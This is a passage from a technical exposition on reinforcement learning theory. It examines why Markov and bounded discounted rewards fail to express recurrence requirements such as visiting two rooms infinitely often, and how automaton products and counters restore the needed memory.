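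Linearity implies that a discounted Markov reward can express a requirement in the known-world sense exactly when some deterministic positional policy meets the requirement with the highest possible probability. If a suitable reward exists, one of its optimal policies is deterministic and positional, and that policy must maximize the probability of meeting the requirement. Conversely, given such a policy, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, so that every optimal agent follows the policy exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, also note that a Markov reward can make any deterministic positional policy optimal, so they regard the known-world question as rather trivial. It is less trivial for recurrence requirements, because in the hub world no deterministic positional policy meets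 the requirement.

Even where a world passes the test, adding up a reward for each subgoal may be the wrong way to write the reward. The survey of multi-objective decision-making adapts an example by White (1982) with one state and three actions. The first action gives a reward of 3 for subgoal one and 0 for subgoal two, the second does the reverse, and the third gives 1 for each. Repeating the third action serves both subgoals at every step. But if the designer gives the subgoals weights w and 1 − w, the actions' weighted rewards are 3w, 3(1 − w) and 1, and the larger of the first two is always at least 1.5. So no choice of weights makes the third action optimal, although rewarding that action directly would.

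### A petrol station and an uncertain detour

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* contains two negative results about limit-average Markov rewards, and each complements the hub-world proof.

In Proposition 4, a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once. From its starting place it can stay there or drive to the station and come back. A run that meets the requirement waits for a while, makes one round trip, and then stays put forever. Its limit average is the reward for staying put, because one round trip does not affect a long-run average. A car that never visits the station has the same limit average, so if the correct policies are optimal, never going is optimal too. Discounting also fails by the test above, because a car that always makes the same choice at its starting place visits the station either never or infinitely often.

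This proof depends on the "exactly once" condition. It does not apply to a recurrence requirement, because changing a finite part of a run does not affect whether the requirement is met, just as it does not affect an average.

Proposition 19 concerns a requirement that does not depend on any finite beginning of the agent's run. The agent has one subgoal, to produce a certain label infinitely often, and one real choice, between actions a and b in the starting state. Action a leads with probability p to a state where the agent produces the label at every step, and otherwise to permanent failure. Action b leaves the agent in the starting state with probability p′, and otherwise makes it produce the label once before returning there.

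The designer must set the reward before knowing p and p′. If both are 1, action a always succeeds and action b never does, because the detour never happens. The reward per step must therefore be higher in the successful state than for waiting at the start. If both probabilities are instead slightly below 1, an agent that keeps choosing b takes the detour infinitely often and meets the requirement with probability 1, while a succeeds only with probability p. But the two average rewards barely change, so a still earns more, and no single reward works for all values of p and p′.

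A designer who knew whether the detour was possible could avoid this problem by rewarding b if it was and the successful state if it was not. Such knowledge would not help in the hub world. All its transitions are certain and known, and no finite beginning affects whether its requirement is met, yet no Markov reward expresses that requirement. This example needs a second subgoal, because with only one room to visit, the agent could go there on every trip.

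### Paying for the crossing

One fix is to reward the agent for moving from one room to the other instead of for being in either. This works if the rooms are adjacent. Suppose the world consists only of A and B with a door between them, and at each step the agent either stays or goes through the door. If each crossing earns a reward of 1 and staying earns 0, every optimal agent crosses at every step.

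Suppose an agent must visit each of three connected rooms, A, B and C, infinitely often. If every crossing between rooms earns the same reward, the agent can maximize its total by shuttling between A and B and never entering C. Rewarding only the crossings from A to B, B to C and C to A fixes this, because the agent then does best by going round the circuit forever. Its current room determines where it should go next, so a deterministic positional policy meets the requirement.

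In the hub world, going from A to B takes two transitions, through H. The transition from H to B is the same whether the agent has just come from A or from B, so a Markov reward cannot single out crossings between A and B. The switch reward identifies these crossings because its reward machine stores the last room.

### Making the agent randomise

An agent without memory can meet the requirement by flipping a coin, so another repair is to pay it for being unpredictable. Many learning algorithms add an *entropy bonus*, which is largest when the agent spreads its choices evenly and 0 when it always makes the same choice. If the agent goes to A with probability q, its value per trip becomes

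q·x + (1 − q)·y + λ·(−q·ln q − (1 − q)·ln(1 − q))

where λ is the weight of the bonus. The maximum is at

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − y)/λ))

which is strictly between 0 and 1 for any x, y and positive λ. In the hub world, every optimal agent therefore visits both rooms infinitely often with probability 1. The bonus is not a Markov reward, because it depends on the probabilities with which the agent acts as well as on what it does.

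The agent still has no reason to visit B as such. With x − y = 1 and λ = 0.1, it goes there on about one in 22,000 trips. If the designer lowers λ to 0 during training, as is often done, the agent is no longer guaranteed to keep visiting B.

The bonus can also make things worse. Suppose H has a third exit, to a cellar the agent can't leave. A careful agent would never use that exit, but with the bonus, the optimal agent takes every exit with positive probability on every trip. It therefore eventually enters the cellar with probability 1, and its satisfaction probability is 0. With a reward of 1 for each room, none for the cellar, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, it picks the cellar about once in 7,400 trips.

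*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* has the agent spread its time evenly over states rather than actions. In the hub world, this means spending equal time in the two rooms, averaged over runs. An agent that flips a fair coin on every trip achieves this, but so does one that flips the coin only once, at the start, and then neglects the other room for the whole run.

In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) treat such goals in general, as convex functions of the shares of time, and show that no fixed Markov reward can express them. Their solution is a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the reward. In the hub world, the second player could raise the reward for whichever room had received fewer visits so far. The reward at any moment would still be a single number for each transition, but it would change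 depending on past visits.

### Maximising the smaller return

Let J_A be the expected discounted return from visits to A alone, and J_B the same for B. The designer could also maximize the smaller of J_A and J_B instead of their sum, an objective Skalse and Abate call *MaxMin*. With a reward of 1 per visit and γ = 0.9, J_A and J_B always add up to 5.26, so the smaller can be at most 2.63. Flipping a fair coin to choose between A and B on every trip achieves this, while "always A" and "always B" each score 0.

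No Markov reward can reproduce MaxMin here, because any such reward gives the fair coin exactly the average of what it gives "always A" and "always B", and so cannot rank the coin above both. Skalse and Abate prove a more general result for discounted rewards. If a Markov reward ranks all policies the same way as an objective built from several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards does too. Markov rewards therefore cannot express MaxMin unless one of the rewards has the smallest return under every policy. They show that, apart from degenerate cases, Markov rewards also cannot express the objectives of maximising the number of returns that reach a threshold or maximising one return once another has reached a threshold.

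Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to a result about groups by the economist John Harsanyi. If a group and its members all rank lotteries by expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In their version, the separate rewards take the place of the members. Their proof needs extra work because policies in a given world can produce only some of the possible lotteries over runs.

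Changing the objective to MaxMin does not guarantee that the agent meets the recurrence requirement either. An agent that flips a fair coin once to choose a room and then goes to that room forever also has J_A = J_B = 2.63, so it is optimal, but it neglects the other room in every run. Any objective that depends only on J_A and J_B has the same problem, because these are averages over runs and the requirement applies to each run.

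For expected returns, MaxMin does not require the agent to keep track of how much of each reward it has received, although Skalse and Abate suggest as an intuition that it may. A positional policy can match the shares, and therefore the expected returns, of any policy with memory. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for an agent that maximises its return under the worst reward in a given set. If the set is compact and convex, meaning roughly that it has no missing edges and contains every mixture of its members, a positional policy is optimal, although it may have to randomise. In the hub world, the set of all mixtures of the reward for A and the reward for B meets this condition and has the same worst case as the two rewards alone.

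Keeping track of past rewards does matter if the score is the smaller of the two returns in each run, averaged over runs. The policy that flips the coin once now scores 0. If the returns are limit averages, any run with a positive score visits both rooms infinitely often. However, a positive score also requires a minimum frequency of visits, which the original requirement does not.

### Whether the trouble lies in using a single number

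The failure of weighted sums bears on a wider dispute about whether reward should be one number. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues quote their argument that a *scalar* reward, a single number at each step, can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. Silver and his co-authors regard methods designed for several objectives as solutions to special cases. They argue that such solutions don't usually generalise, whereas a solution to the general problem of maximising cumulative reward would also solve the special cases.

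Vamplew and colleagues reply that scalar reward is itself the special case, because it is a vector with one component. They make three further points:

- A weighted sum can never select some compromises, such as the third action in White's example. A strict order of priority between objectives may have no scalar representation at all.
- An agent that learns about each reward separately can adapt quickly if their relative importance changes, whereas an agent that sees only the total has nothing to go on.
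- Evolution selects for a single thing, reproductive fitness, but the animals it has produced have many separate drives. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and Vamplew and colleagues conclude that a single reward signal could not combine the two.

The hub world supports the first point only for Markov rewards. The switch reward is also a single number at each step, and it makes every optimal agent alternate, so the hub world is not a counterexample to scalar reward in general. Abel and colleagues quote a common statement of the "reward hypothesis", which says that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal that the agent receives. That wording does not require the signal to depend only on the current transition.

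A vector of Markov rewards does not solve the problem by itself either. Vamplew and colleagues claim that agents with vector rewards can directly optimise any desired measure of utility. The recurrence requirement is an exception if utility depends only on the expected discounted return of each component, because alternating between the subgoals gives the same J_A and J_B as flipping a suitably weighted coin once and serving only the chosen subgoal from then on.

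The argument from pain and hunger is also weaker than it looks, because a scalar reward can depend on the animal's bodily state. Food can bring little reward after a meal and a lot after a fast. An animal with this reward keeps returning to food because its hunger records how long ago it last ate. The state of the hub world contains no record of the last visit to B.

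## Why discounting fails even when the reward has memory

One bit of memory was enough to make every optimal agent in the hub world alternate. Suppose now that the reward at each step can depend on the whole history of the run. The switch reward shows that such a reward can express the recurrence requirement in the known-world sense, and the argument about the coin's bias q shows that it cannot do so in the ranking sense. Discounted sums of such rewards also fail in the threshold and all-worlds senses, as long as the rewards stay within fixed bounds.

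### Runs that share a long beginning

Let all rewards lie between two fixed numbers that are D apart. If two runs agree for their first n steps, they earn the same rewards over those steps, because the reward at a step depends only on what has happened so far. After that the rewards can differ by at most D per step, so the two returns differ by at most

Dγⁿ + Dγⁿ⁺¹ + Dγⁿ⁺² + … = Dγⁿ / (1 − γ)

With D = 1 and γ = 0.9, two runs that share their first 200 steps have returns that differ by at most about seven billionths, whatever happens afterwards.

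Suppose there is a number c such that a run of the hub world meets the recurrence requirement exactly when its return is at least c. This assumption leads to a contradiction in three steps.

1. Take a run that neglects a room, such as H A H A H A … Its return is below c by some amount δ > 0.
2. Choose n so large that Dγⁿ / (1 − γ) is less than δ. Every run that begins with the same n steps then also has a return below c.
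3. After those n steps, the agent can start to alternate. The resulting run meets the requirement, so its return should be at least c, but step 2 puts it below c.

Requiring a return of more than c, instead of at least c, does not help. An alternating run would then earn more than c, and if the agent abandons B after n steps of it, the return is still above c for large enough n, although the new run violates the requirement. Allowing ties does not help much either. Suppose runs that meet the requirement must earn at least c, and runs that violate it at most c. Every violating run shares arbitrarily long beginnings with satisfying ones, so its return cannot be below c and must equal c. By the same argument, every satisfying run also earns exactly c, so all runs have the same return.

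The only property of the hub world that the argument uses is that, at every point, the agent can still either meet the requirement or violate it. The argument therefore applies to any number of subgoals, in any world where the agent always has both options.

### The same argument in terms of open and closed sets

The proof has a topological form, which shows exactly which requirements a threshold on a discounted return can express. The distance between two different runs is 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of initial steps they share. A set of runs is *open* if every run in it has a finite beginning that guarantees membership. The *closed* sets are Alpern and Schneider's safety properties, for which every violating run has a finite beginning that reveals the violation. The *dense* sets are their liveness properties, which no finite beginning can rule out.

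*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) extends this classification from yes-or-no requirements to functions that give each run a value. The paper considers a hypothetical monitor that watches a run and tracks which final values are still possible. For a discounted return, the possible values after n steps lie in an interval no wider than Dγⁿ / (1 − γ), so the interval shrinks to a point as n grows. For the recurrence requirement, "yes" and "no" both remain possible after any number of steps. A long-run average can also leave all its values possible. Boker and colleagues point out that for a system's average response time, every non-negative number, and infinity, remains possible after any finite observation.

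They call a function *discounting* if, for every ε > 0, there is an n such that any two runs that agree for the first n steps have values that differ by less than ε. Besides sums weighted by powers of γ, this definition covers sums in which the reward at step t has weight 1/(t + 1)² and returns with a different discount factor in each state. They prove that a real-valued function is discounting exactly when, for every number v, the runs with value at least v form a closed set and the runs with value more than v form an open set.

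The recurrence requirement is a countable intersection of open sets, but is itself neither open nor closed. For each n, let Uₙ be the set of runs that visit both A and B after step n. A run meets the requirement exactly when it belongs to every Uₙ, and each Uₙ is open because later steps cannot undo the visits. The requirement is also dense, because it is a liveness property. If "return at least c" expressed the requirement, the requirement would be closed as well as dense. It would then contain every run, so no run could violate the requirement.

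The next table applies this to four requirements, in a hub world where H has an extra exit to a cellar.

| Requirement | Return at least c | Return more than c |
|---|---|---|
| Enter B on the first trip | yes | yes |
| Never enter the cellar | yes | no |
| Enter B at least once | no | yes |
| Enter both rooms infinitely often | no | no |

For "never enter the cellar", the designer can give a reward of 1 per step until the agent first enters the cellar. The return is then 1/(1 − γ) if the agent never enters, and less otherwise. For "enter B at least once", the designer can give a single positive reward on the first visit, which makes the return positive exactly when the agent enters B.

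Boker and colleagues also consider automata that are more flexible than reward machines because they may be nondeterministic. The same run can then have several possible sequences of weights, and its value is the highest discounted sum among them (strictly, the least upper bound). They show that these automata are all discounting as well, so nondeterminism does not help.

### Why the rewards have to be bounded

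If the rewards may grow without limit, a threshold can work. Say that the agent completes a round whenever it enters B after having been in A since its last visit to B. Let the reward for the k-th round, if the agent completes it at step t, be

1 / (2ᵏγᵗ)

The factor γᵗ in the return cancels the γᵗ in the reward, so the k-th round contributes 1/2ᵏ, however late it comes. The return is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 if the agent completes infinitely many rounds, and 1 − 1/2ᴷ if it stops after K. The requirement therefore holds exactly when the return is at least 1.

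This reward cancels the discounting. At γ = 0.9, an agent that completes its first round at step 200 receives a reward of about 700 million. A reward machine in a finite world cannot keep increasing rewards with the step number in this way, because it has finitely many states and transitions and so only finitely many different rewards.

Even this reward does not express the requirement in the all-worlds sense. A threshold on the return can classify single runs correctly, but an agent that maximises the average return can still choose the wrong action. An action that lets the agent complete exactly three rounds has an expected return of 0.875, while an action that lets it continue forever with probability 0.6 and otherwise traps it at once has an expected return of only 0.6.

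### A reward chosen before the probabilities are known

In the all-worlds sense, the failure follows from the theorem of Alur and colleagues that no bounded discounted reward, however much it remembers, expresses "reach the goal at least once". Their counterexample has four states that matter:

- At the *start*, the agent chooses between a direct action and a detour.
- The direct action leads to the *goal* with probability p, and otherwise to a *dead end*.
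- The detour leads to a *waiting room*. At each step there, the agent stays with probability q and otherwise moves to the goal.

Once it has left the start, the agent has no more choices.

The designer knows all this except p and q. We can assume the reward lies between 0 and 1, since rescaling bounded rewards does not change which policies are optimal. The proof then compares two worlds.

In the first world, p = q = 1, so the direct action is certain to reach the goal and the detour leaves the agent in the waiting room forever. Let G be the return of the run that goes straight to the goal, and W the return of the run that waits forever. If W were at least as large as G, the detour would be optimal even though it never reaches the goal. So the reward must make G larger than W by some amount ε > 0.

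In the second world, p and q are both slightly below 1. The agent in the waiting room now eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, so the detour has satisfaction probability 1. The direct action has satisfaction probability p < 1, so only the detour is acceptable.

The returns have barely changed, though. Choose t so large that all rewards from step t on add up to at most ε/2, then choose q so close to 1 that the agent is almost certain to spend the first t steps waiting. If it does, its return is at most W + ε/2, whatever happens later. The other cases can be made so improbable that they raise the detour's expected return above W + ε/2 by at most an arbitrarily small amount. The direct action's expected return is at least pG, which approaches G = W + ε as p approaches 1. With p and q close enough to 1, the direct action therefore still has the higher return, and the reward-optimal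 policy does not maximise the probability of reaching the goal.

For example, suppose the agent earns 1 for each step into or within the goal and nothing elsewhere, with γ = 0.99, p = 0.9 and q = 0.999. The expected return is 90 for the direct action but only about 9 for the detour. The detour makes the agent wait a thousand steps on average, and by then discounting has removed most of the reward's value.

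The designer could reward the agent for waiting. A reward of 0.999 per step on the detour makes waiting forever worth 99.9, just below the 100 for going straight to the goal. With the same p and q, the agent would now choose the detour. But if p is 0.9999 instead of 0.9, the direct action earns 99.99 and the detour earns 99.91, so the agent again takes the risk. For any positive gap between G and W, some values of p and q make the agent take the risk, and the first world does not allow a gap of zero.

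### From reaching a goal once to recurring subgoals

The theorem also holds for recurrence because the agent in this example never leaves the goal once it reaches it. It visits the goal infinitely often exactly when it visits it at least once, so the two requirements are equally likely to be satisfied under every policy. Every discounted reward for "visit the goal infinitely often" therefore fails with the same p and q.

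For two subgoals, we can replace the goal with two rooms, A and B, that the agent must alternate between forever once it reaches them. The agent then visits both rooms infinitely often if it reaches them, and visits neither if it doesn't. The rest of the proof is unchanged, because it relies only on the size of the rewards and the fact that the agent has no choice left.

Fixed bounds matter here, as they did for the threshold. If the designer could give a reward of 1/γᵗ for first reaching the goal at step t, the expected return would equal the probability of reaching it, in every world. When the task has a deadline, such as "reach the goal within T steps", this reward never exceeds 1/γᵀ, so a bounded discounted reward expresses the requirement in the all-worlds sense. The theorem depends on there being no deadline, because the proof makes the agent wait longer than any time the designer could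 have planned for.

Alur and colleagues add that a similar proof works for safety requirements. "Never enter the cellar", for example, can be expressed in the threshold sense but not in the all-worlds sense. If the reward is 1 per step until the agent first enters the cellar, and γ = 0.99, only a run that avoids the cellar forever earns the full 100, so a threshold of 100 classifies every run correctly. But an agent that stays out for a thousand steps and then walks in earns 99.996, which is more than the expected return of 99 for an agent that runs a 1% risk of falling in at the very beginning and is safe afterwards. The first agent is certain to violate the requirement, while the second meets it with probability 0.99.

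*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* explains the impossibility informally by saying that discounted rewards cannot capture infinite-horizon tasks such as reachability or safety. This is right when the reward must be chosen without knowing the probabilities. It is too strong for single runs, where a threshold on the discounted sum can capture reachability or safety. Of the three kinds of task, only recurrence cannot be captured in either setting.

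### The lift and the stairs

The four-state example is constructed so that every reward fails, and its waiting room is a little artificial. The same failure can arise from a natural reward, as a more ordinary case shows.

A robot has to visit room A on one floor and room B on another, infinitely often. It starts one step outside A. Each time it is in A, it chooses a way to B and back:

- The lift takes 2 steps for the round trip. On each round trip it breaks down with probability p before the robot gets back, and the robot is then stuck in it forever.
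- The stairs take 20 steps for the round trip and never fail.

The designer gives a reward of 1 for each completed round. This seems sensible, since a round includes both rooms and the robot gets no reward for serving only one of them.

If the robot always takes the lift, it survives n rounds with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 0. Its satisfaction probability is therefore 0 for any positive p. If it always takes the stairs, its satisfaction probability is 1. The expected returns are

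lift: (1 − p)γ² / (1 − (1 − p)γ²)

stairs: γ²⁰ / (1 − γ²⁰)

With p = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the lift is worth about 32.7 and the stairs about 4.5. An agent that maximises its return takes the lift every time and completes 99 rounds on average before it gets stuck.

Both formulas have the form x/(1 − x), which increases with x. The stairs are therefore better exactly when γ²⁰ exceeds (1 − p)γ², that is, when

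γ > (1 − p)^(1/18)

The number 18 is how many more steps the stairs take than the lift. Maximising a discounted return is the same as maximising an undiscounted total in a world that ends with probability 1 − γ at every step. Alur and colleagues use this equivalence to replace several state-dependent discount factors with a single one. They add a state in which the agent can earn nothing more and send it there with a suitable probability. For an agent with γ = 0.99, each extra step on the stairs is as bad as a 1% chance that the world ends, and 18 extra steps are as bad as a chance of about 16.5%. The agent therefore prefers any lift that breaks down less often than that, including one that lasts only seven round trips on average.

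For p = 0.01, the stairs have the higher expected return only if γ is above 0.99944. For p = 0.000001, γ has to be above about 0.99999994. The table gives the expected returns for several discount factors.

| γ | Lift, p = 0.01 | Lift, p = 0.000001 | Stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 32.7 | 49.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.999 | 82.5 | 499 | 49.5 |
| 0.9999 | 97.1 | 4,974 | 499.5 |
| 0.99999999 | 99.0 | about 980,000 | about 5,000,000 |

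A safer lift makes the problem worse, because γ has to be closer to 1 the smaller p is, even though any positive p gives the lift a satisfaction probability of 0. The problem disappears at p = 0, where the lift meets the requirement too. The satisfaction probability jumps at that point, while the discounted return changes smoothly.

A reward of 1 for every step in which the robot is not stuck would work in this building. All policies that avoid a breakdown would tie at 1/(1 − γ), and every use of a lift that can fail would lower the return. This works because getting stuck is the only way to fail here. If the robot could also stand still in A, it could earn the full return without ever going to B. The lift example therefore shows only that rewarding rounds fails, and the theorem of Alur and colleagues is needed to show that no other bounded reward would work in every world.

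### Taking γ close to 1

An obvious response to the table is to choose γ close enough to 1. This draws on David Blackwell's 1962 proof that every finite MDP with Markov rewards has a *Blackwell-optimal* policy, one that maximises the discounted return for all discount factors from some point up to 1. The result still holds when a finite reward machine supplies the rewards, because the machine's state can be added to the state of the world.

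*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines a proof. For a fixed deterministic positional policy, the returns from the different states solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients depend on γ, so each return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' returns from the same state is also such a ratio, so it is either always zero or zero for only finitely many values of γ. Because there are finitely many policies and states, there is a largest γ below 1 at which any two of these returns cross, and the ranking of the policies does not change above it.

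Grand-Clément and Petrik add a point that earlier work had often missed. It is not enough to know from which γ on a Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal, because other policies may tie with it at some higher γ. In one of their examples, an agent has three actions, with returns

1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ²

Only the first action is Blackwell-optimal, and it is optimal for every γ from ½ up. But at γ = ¾ the third action also has a return of exactly 1, so an algorithm that solves the problem for γ = ¾ may choose the wrong action. They define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the value of γ above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal, and they prove that it is below 1 in every finite MDP. It is ¾ in this example and (1 − p)^(1/18) for the lift and the stairs.

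The example also shows that a larger γ is not always an improvement. The first action is optimal up to γ = ¼, the second is better between ¼ and ½, and then the first is optimal again. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that the ranking of two policies can reverse any number of times before it stops changing.

Blackwell's theorem guarantees that the optimal policies stop changing, but not that they meet the requirement. Suppose the lift fails on its first trip with probability 0.01 and otherwise works forever. An agent that takes it expects 0.99 times the reward it would get from a perfect lift, which is still about ten times the reward from the stairs when γ is close to 1. The agent therefore takes the lift at every γ and meets the requirement with probability 0.99, although the stairs would meet it with probability 1. If the reward is given per round, even a designer who knows this world completely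 cannot find a discount factor large enough to make the agent take the stairs.

Better rewards remove this obstacle. Alur and colleagues describe schemes from the literature for which a large enough γ exists in every finite world. But the γ that is large enough depends on the transition probabilities. The reply "take γ close to 1" therefore runs together two statements that differ in the order of their quantifiers:

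- For every world, there is a γ below 1 that is large enough.
- There is a γ below 1 that is large enough for every world.

The first claim is true for such schemes, but the second is false for every bounded reward, by the theorem about the direct action and the detour. In the lift example, whatever γ the designer has chosen, the scheme fails for a lift whose breakdown probability is between 0 and 1 − γ¹⁸.

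Partial knowledge of the probabilities can be enough. If the designer of the round reward knows that the lift is either perfect or breaks down at least once in a thousand trips on average, any γ above 0.99995 will do. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove a general bound of this kind. Suppose that all transition probabilities are fractions with denominator m, and all rewards are fractions with denominator m and numerators of size at most r. Then the Blackwell discount factor is less than 1 − η, where

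η = 1 / (2·N^(N/2 + 2)·(L + 1)^N), with N = 2S − 1 and L = 2·S·r·m^(2S)·4^S

and S is the number of states. The proof uses the fact that two different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients cannot be arbitrarily close together. One γ thus works for all worlds that share the same limits on S, r and m, in the sense that all its optimal policies are Blackwell-optimal. Alur and colleagues escape the bound because they let p and q come as close to 1 as they like, which requires ever larger denominators.

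The bound is far too conservative to be useful in practice. For the three states of the hub world, with a reward of 1 for entering A and 0 otherwise, η is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, so small that double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − η to exactly 1. Yet "always A" is the only optimal policy in this case for every γ, so the true Blackwell discount factor is 0. Grand-Clément and Petrik name tighter bounds as a direction for future work. They wanted an algorithm for fully known MDPs, and the bound is sufficient for that because the number of digits needed to write η grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

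Blackwell-optimal policies also maximise the limit-average reward, so a designer could avoid guessing a discount factor γ by maximising the average directly. The choice of reward still matters, though. Alur and colleagues prove that no single limit-average reward machine that reads only the labels can express even □◇*b* in all worlds.

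## Adding memory: counters, automaton products and reward machines

In the hub world, one bit that records the last room is enough to make alternation optimal under a discounted reward. Other requirements and worlds need different records. A general method from verification finds them by translating the requirement into an automaton, letting the automaton follow the run, and showing its current state to the agent. This method needs some care with recurrence requirements, because the smallest automaton for "a and b infinitely often" has a single state and therefore records nothing.

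### Automata that read infinite runs

A *deterministic automaton* has finitely many states, including a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and set of labels. It reads the labels of each state of the world when the agent enters that state. As before, a Büchi automaton accepts a run if at least one of its accepting transitions occurs infinitely often. A generalized Büchi automaton has k sets of accepting transitions, and at least one transition from each set must occur infinitely often.

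Deterministic automata with these acceptance rules cannot recognise every LTL formula. One that they miss is ◇□*a*, "from some point on, always a". Two other kinds of automaton cover such cases:

- A *Rabin automaton* is deterministic and has a list of pairs (Aᵢ, Rᵢ) of sets of states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, some state in Aᵢ recurs infinitely often and every state in Rᵢ occurs only finitely often.
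- A *limit-deterministic Büchi automaton* has two parts. It starts in the first and may jump once to the second, without reading anything. The second part is deterministic and contains all the accepting transitions. For ◇□*a*, the jump amounts to a guess that a will hold from now on.

In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) describes how reinforcement learning moved from Rabin automata towards limit-deterministic ones. Sadigh and colleagues combined a Rabin automaton with a simple discounted reward in 2014, but Hahn and colleagues proved in 2019 that this approach does not guarantee an optimal policy. Limit-deterministic automata suit a learning agent better because it can treat the jump as one more action.

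Some automata that guess are unsafe to use this way. Suppose an automaton must guess at H whether the next room will be A or B, and gets stuck if it is wrong. It accepts every run of the hub world, because every run has a sequence of correct guesses. But if a coin decides which room comes next, an agent that must guess in advance will eventually guess wrong. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires an automaton that is *good for MDPs*, meaning that in every MDP, an agent that makes the guesses as it goes can reach the same satisfaction probability as if it knew the future.

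A recurrence requirement needs neither Rabin pairs nor guesses. A deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise it for any number of subgoals.

### The product of a world and an automaton

The *product* combines an MDP and a deterministic automaton into a single, larger MDP:

1. Its states are pairs (s, q), where s is a state of the world and q is a state of the automaton. It starts in the pair of the two starting states.
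2. Its actions are those of the world.
3. If an action moves the world from s to s′ with probability p, it moves the product from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability p, where q′ is the state that the automaton enters from q when it reads the labels of s′.
4. A transition of the product is accepting if the automaton's part of it is accepting.

The automaton tracks the world without affecting it, so each run of the world corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probabilities. A policy's satisfaction probability therefore stays the same. However, the product has more positional policies, because they can also depend on the automaton state q. In the original world, a positional policy on the product is a finite-memory policy whose memory states are the automaton's states.

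A planner who knows the transition probabilities can find an optimal policy by finding *accepting end components*. An end component is a part of the product in which the agent can stay forever and reach every state from every other. It is accepting if it contains what the acceptance condition requires and nothing the condition forbids. The planner maximises the probability of reaching an accepting end component, then has the agent repeatedly head for an accepting transition inside it. If there is a single set of accepting transitions, the agent's target never changes, so it can choose each action from its current product state alone. Kazemi and colleagues note that such positional policies are then optimal.

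With k sets of accepting transitions, the policy has to change its target after each success. A deterministic positional policy can do this only if the product state records the success.

### An automaton that recognises the requirement but adds no memory

The generalized Büchi automaton for □◇*a* ∧ □◇*b* needs only one state, x, so every transition loops from x back to x. The transition that reads *a* belongs to the first accepting set, the one that reads *b* belongs to the second, and the one that reads no label belongs to neither. The automaton accepts exactly the runs that visit both rooms infinitely often.

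Its product with the hub world has the states (H, x), (A, x) and (B, x), so it has the same structure as the hub world. The two deterministic positional policies are still "always A" and "always B". The whole product is an accepting end component, but the agent can stay inside it forever without visiting B. The automaton therefore classifies every run correctly but doesn't help the agent produce one that meets the requirement.

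Marking states instead of transitions does not solve the problem. The automaton then needs separate states for "just read *a*", "just read *b*" and "read nothing". But H has no label, so the automaton is always in the "read nothing" state when the agent has to choose.

Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio observed this failure in an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020). A simulated robot moves among eight rooms and a corridor, and it must keep entering two of the rooms from the corridor while never entering four of the others. The automaton has one state for normal operation and another for having entered a forbidden room. They trained the robot with an earlier method that keeps a list of the accepting sets not yet visited and rewards the robot for visiting one of them. The resulting policy violated the formula. As long as the robot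 avoids the forbidden rooms, the product is in the same state every time the robot is in the corridor, so a deterministic policy always sends it to the same room.

The reward in that method depended on memory that the robot could not observe. The robot would therefore have had to randomise, like an agent that earns the switch reward without seeing which room it entered last, but Q-learning, the algorithm in this experiment, looks for deterministic policies.

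### A counter for the subgoal that is due

The standard remedy is to turn the k accepting sets into one. Put the subgoals in some order g₁, …, gₖ. The *counter automaton* has states 1 to k, and being in state i means that gᵢ is due. It works as follows:

- It starts in state 1.
- If it is in state i and reads a label set that contains gᵢ, it moves on to state i + 1, or from state k back to state 1.
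- Otherwise it stays where it is.
- The only accepting transitions are those from k back to 1, the *wrap-arounds*.

This is a plain Büchi automaton. Its product with a world of n states has at most kn states, one copy of the world for each subgoal that may be due.

It accepts exactly the runs that meet the recurrence requirement. Suppose every subgoal recurs. The agent will eventually serve whichever subgoal is due, so the counter never gets stuck. It wraps around after at most k advances and, by the same argument, does so infinitely often. Conversely, suppose the counter wraps around infinitely often. Between consecutive wrap-arounds it passes through all k states, and it can leave state i only when the agent serves gᵢ, so each subgoal is served infinitely often.

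The proof does not require the agent to serve the subgoals in any particular order. Oura and colleagues write that the conversion to a plain Büchi automaton fixes the order of visits, but it fixes only the order in which visits count and does not reject any run for using another order. Suppose an agent repeatedly serves three subgoals in the order g₃, g₂, g₁. The counter advances on the third, fifth and seventh visits, and so on, wrapping around once every six visits. With k subgoals in reverse order, a wrap-around takes k − 1 full rounds. If the agent serves several subgoals at the same moment, the counter can advance by one step without counting the others, because they will recur anyway.

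In the hub world, let A be due first. The product then has four reachable states: the hub with A due, the hub with B due, room A with B due, and room B with A due. A deterministic positional policy now makes two separate choices at the hub, one for each room that can be due. The policy that always goes to the room that is due alternates between A and B forever, so it satisfies the requirement with probability 1.

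A deterministic agent that has to work in any world needs a counter at least this large. If a hub has k rooms, the agent must make k different choices there, which takes at least k memory states.

### A record of everything served so far

Oura and colleagues use a larger memory that lets the agent serve the subgoals in any order. Their *augmented automaton* keeps one bit for each subgoal, which shows whether the agent has served it since the last reset. Once all the bits are 1, they reset to 0. The agent receives a fixed positive reward whenever it serves a subgoal whose bit is still 0.

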